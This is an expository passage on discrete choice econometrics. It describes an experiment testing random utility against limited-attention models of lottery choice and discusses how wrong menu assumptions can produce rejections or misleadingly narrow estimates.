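An experimenter can assign menus at random but cannot make people look at every option. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, studied this using 12,297 choices by 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The options were five lotteries, one of which paid 50 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and a default that paid 12 tokens for certain.

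Each person saw either all five lotteries or two menus that split the five between them, and the experiment covered every possible menu. To make the lotteries take effort to consider, the researchers wrote each prize as an arithmetic problem. The problems were long at the high level of difficulty, shorter at the medium level and very short at the low level, and people chose from each of their menus at all three levels. The default was always visible and needed no arithmetic.

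The researchers compared random utility with three models of limited attention. In all three, people have different preferences, but what they notice is unrelated to what they like. They take the default only if they notice no lottery, so the researchers can infer how attention works from the share who take it at each menu. Suppose people notice each lottery independently, and take the default 20% of the time when only the first lottery is available and 30% when only the second is. With both available, they should take it 6% of the time. Once the researchers know how attention works, they can calculate what people would choose if they noticed every lottery and apply Kitamura and Stoye's test to the result.

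| Model | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Independent attention to each lottery | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Attention to a randomly drawn category | Not rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Logit attention | Not rejected | Not rejected | Not rejected |

In the logit attention model, every set of lotteries has a weight, and people consider each available set with probability proportional to its weight. It was the only one of the four models that the researchers did not reject at any of the three costs. When they combined the data from all three costs, they again rejected random utility but not logit attention.

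Random utility passed the test at high cost, where attention was probably worst. Using the logit attention model and a standard model of risk aversion, Aguiar and colleagues estimate that about 24% of people missed their best option at high cost, 17% at medium cost and 4% at low cost. Random utility can fit such data by counting people who noticed nothing as liking the default best. It can therefore pass the test even though the preferences it implies are wrong. The researchers exposed this problem by comparing choices at high and low cost. Under random utility, they rejected the hypothesis that the same distribution of preferences explained both sets of choices. Under logit attention, they could not reject it.

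*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023, *Quantitative Economics*) describes the 12,297 choices as independent, but each person chose from the same menu three times. If the combined test does not account for this, it understates the sampling error and may reject too easily. The rejection at medium cost is less exposed to this problem, because each person chose from a menu only once at that cost.

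### Rejection, wide ranges and wrong menus

A significant rejection means that the rules and the menu assumptions cannot both be right. Sometimes the analyst can tell which is wrong. In the three-brand example with ε = 0.2, brand a can have at most 80% of sales, whatever rules people follow. If 830 of 1,000 sampled purchases are a, its share exceeds that limit by about 2.4 standard errors, so the menu assumption is wrong. To match the observed share, ε would have to be at least 0.32.

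If sales are instead 75%, 5% and 20%, rules 1, 2 and 3 cannot explain them with ε = 0.2, and the violation is far too large to be due to chance. The analyst could repair the model by raising ε to about 0.53, or she could keep the audit and allow the ordering acb, with 75% of people following it and the rest following rule 1. She cannot tell from the sales figures which repair is better.

The complete-ignorance model allows rule 1 any share from 0 to 0.9, and a larger sample would change that range very little. The model passes every test because any sales figures for the three brands are consistent with it.

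A narrow range also doesn't show that the assumptions are right. Suppose sales are 79%, 20% and 1%, and ε is 0.2. The share of rule 1 is then between 98% and 98.75%, but this range is narrow only because the data are almost impossible under this assumption. Without the audit, the range would be 0 to 99%.

Wrong assumptions about the menus may also go undetected. Suppose again that 90% of people follow rule 1 and brand a is often out of stock, but the analyst believes all four menus are equally common. Her model fits the sales perfectly and gives rule 1 a share of 77%. With 1,000 purchases, the 95% confidence interval would be 73% to 81%. With 100,000 purchases, it would be 76.7% to 77.5%, a tenth as wide, and would still exclude the true share of 90%.
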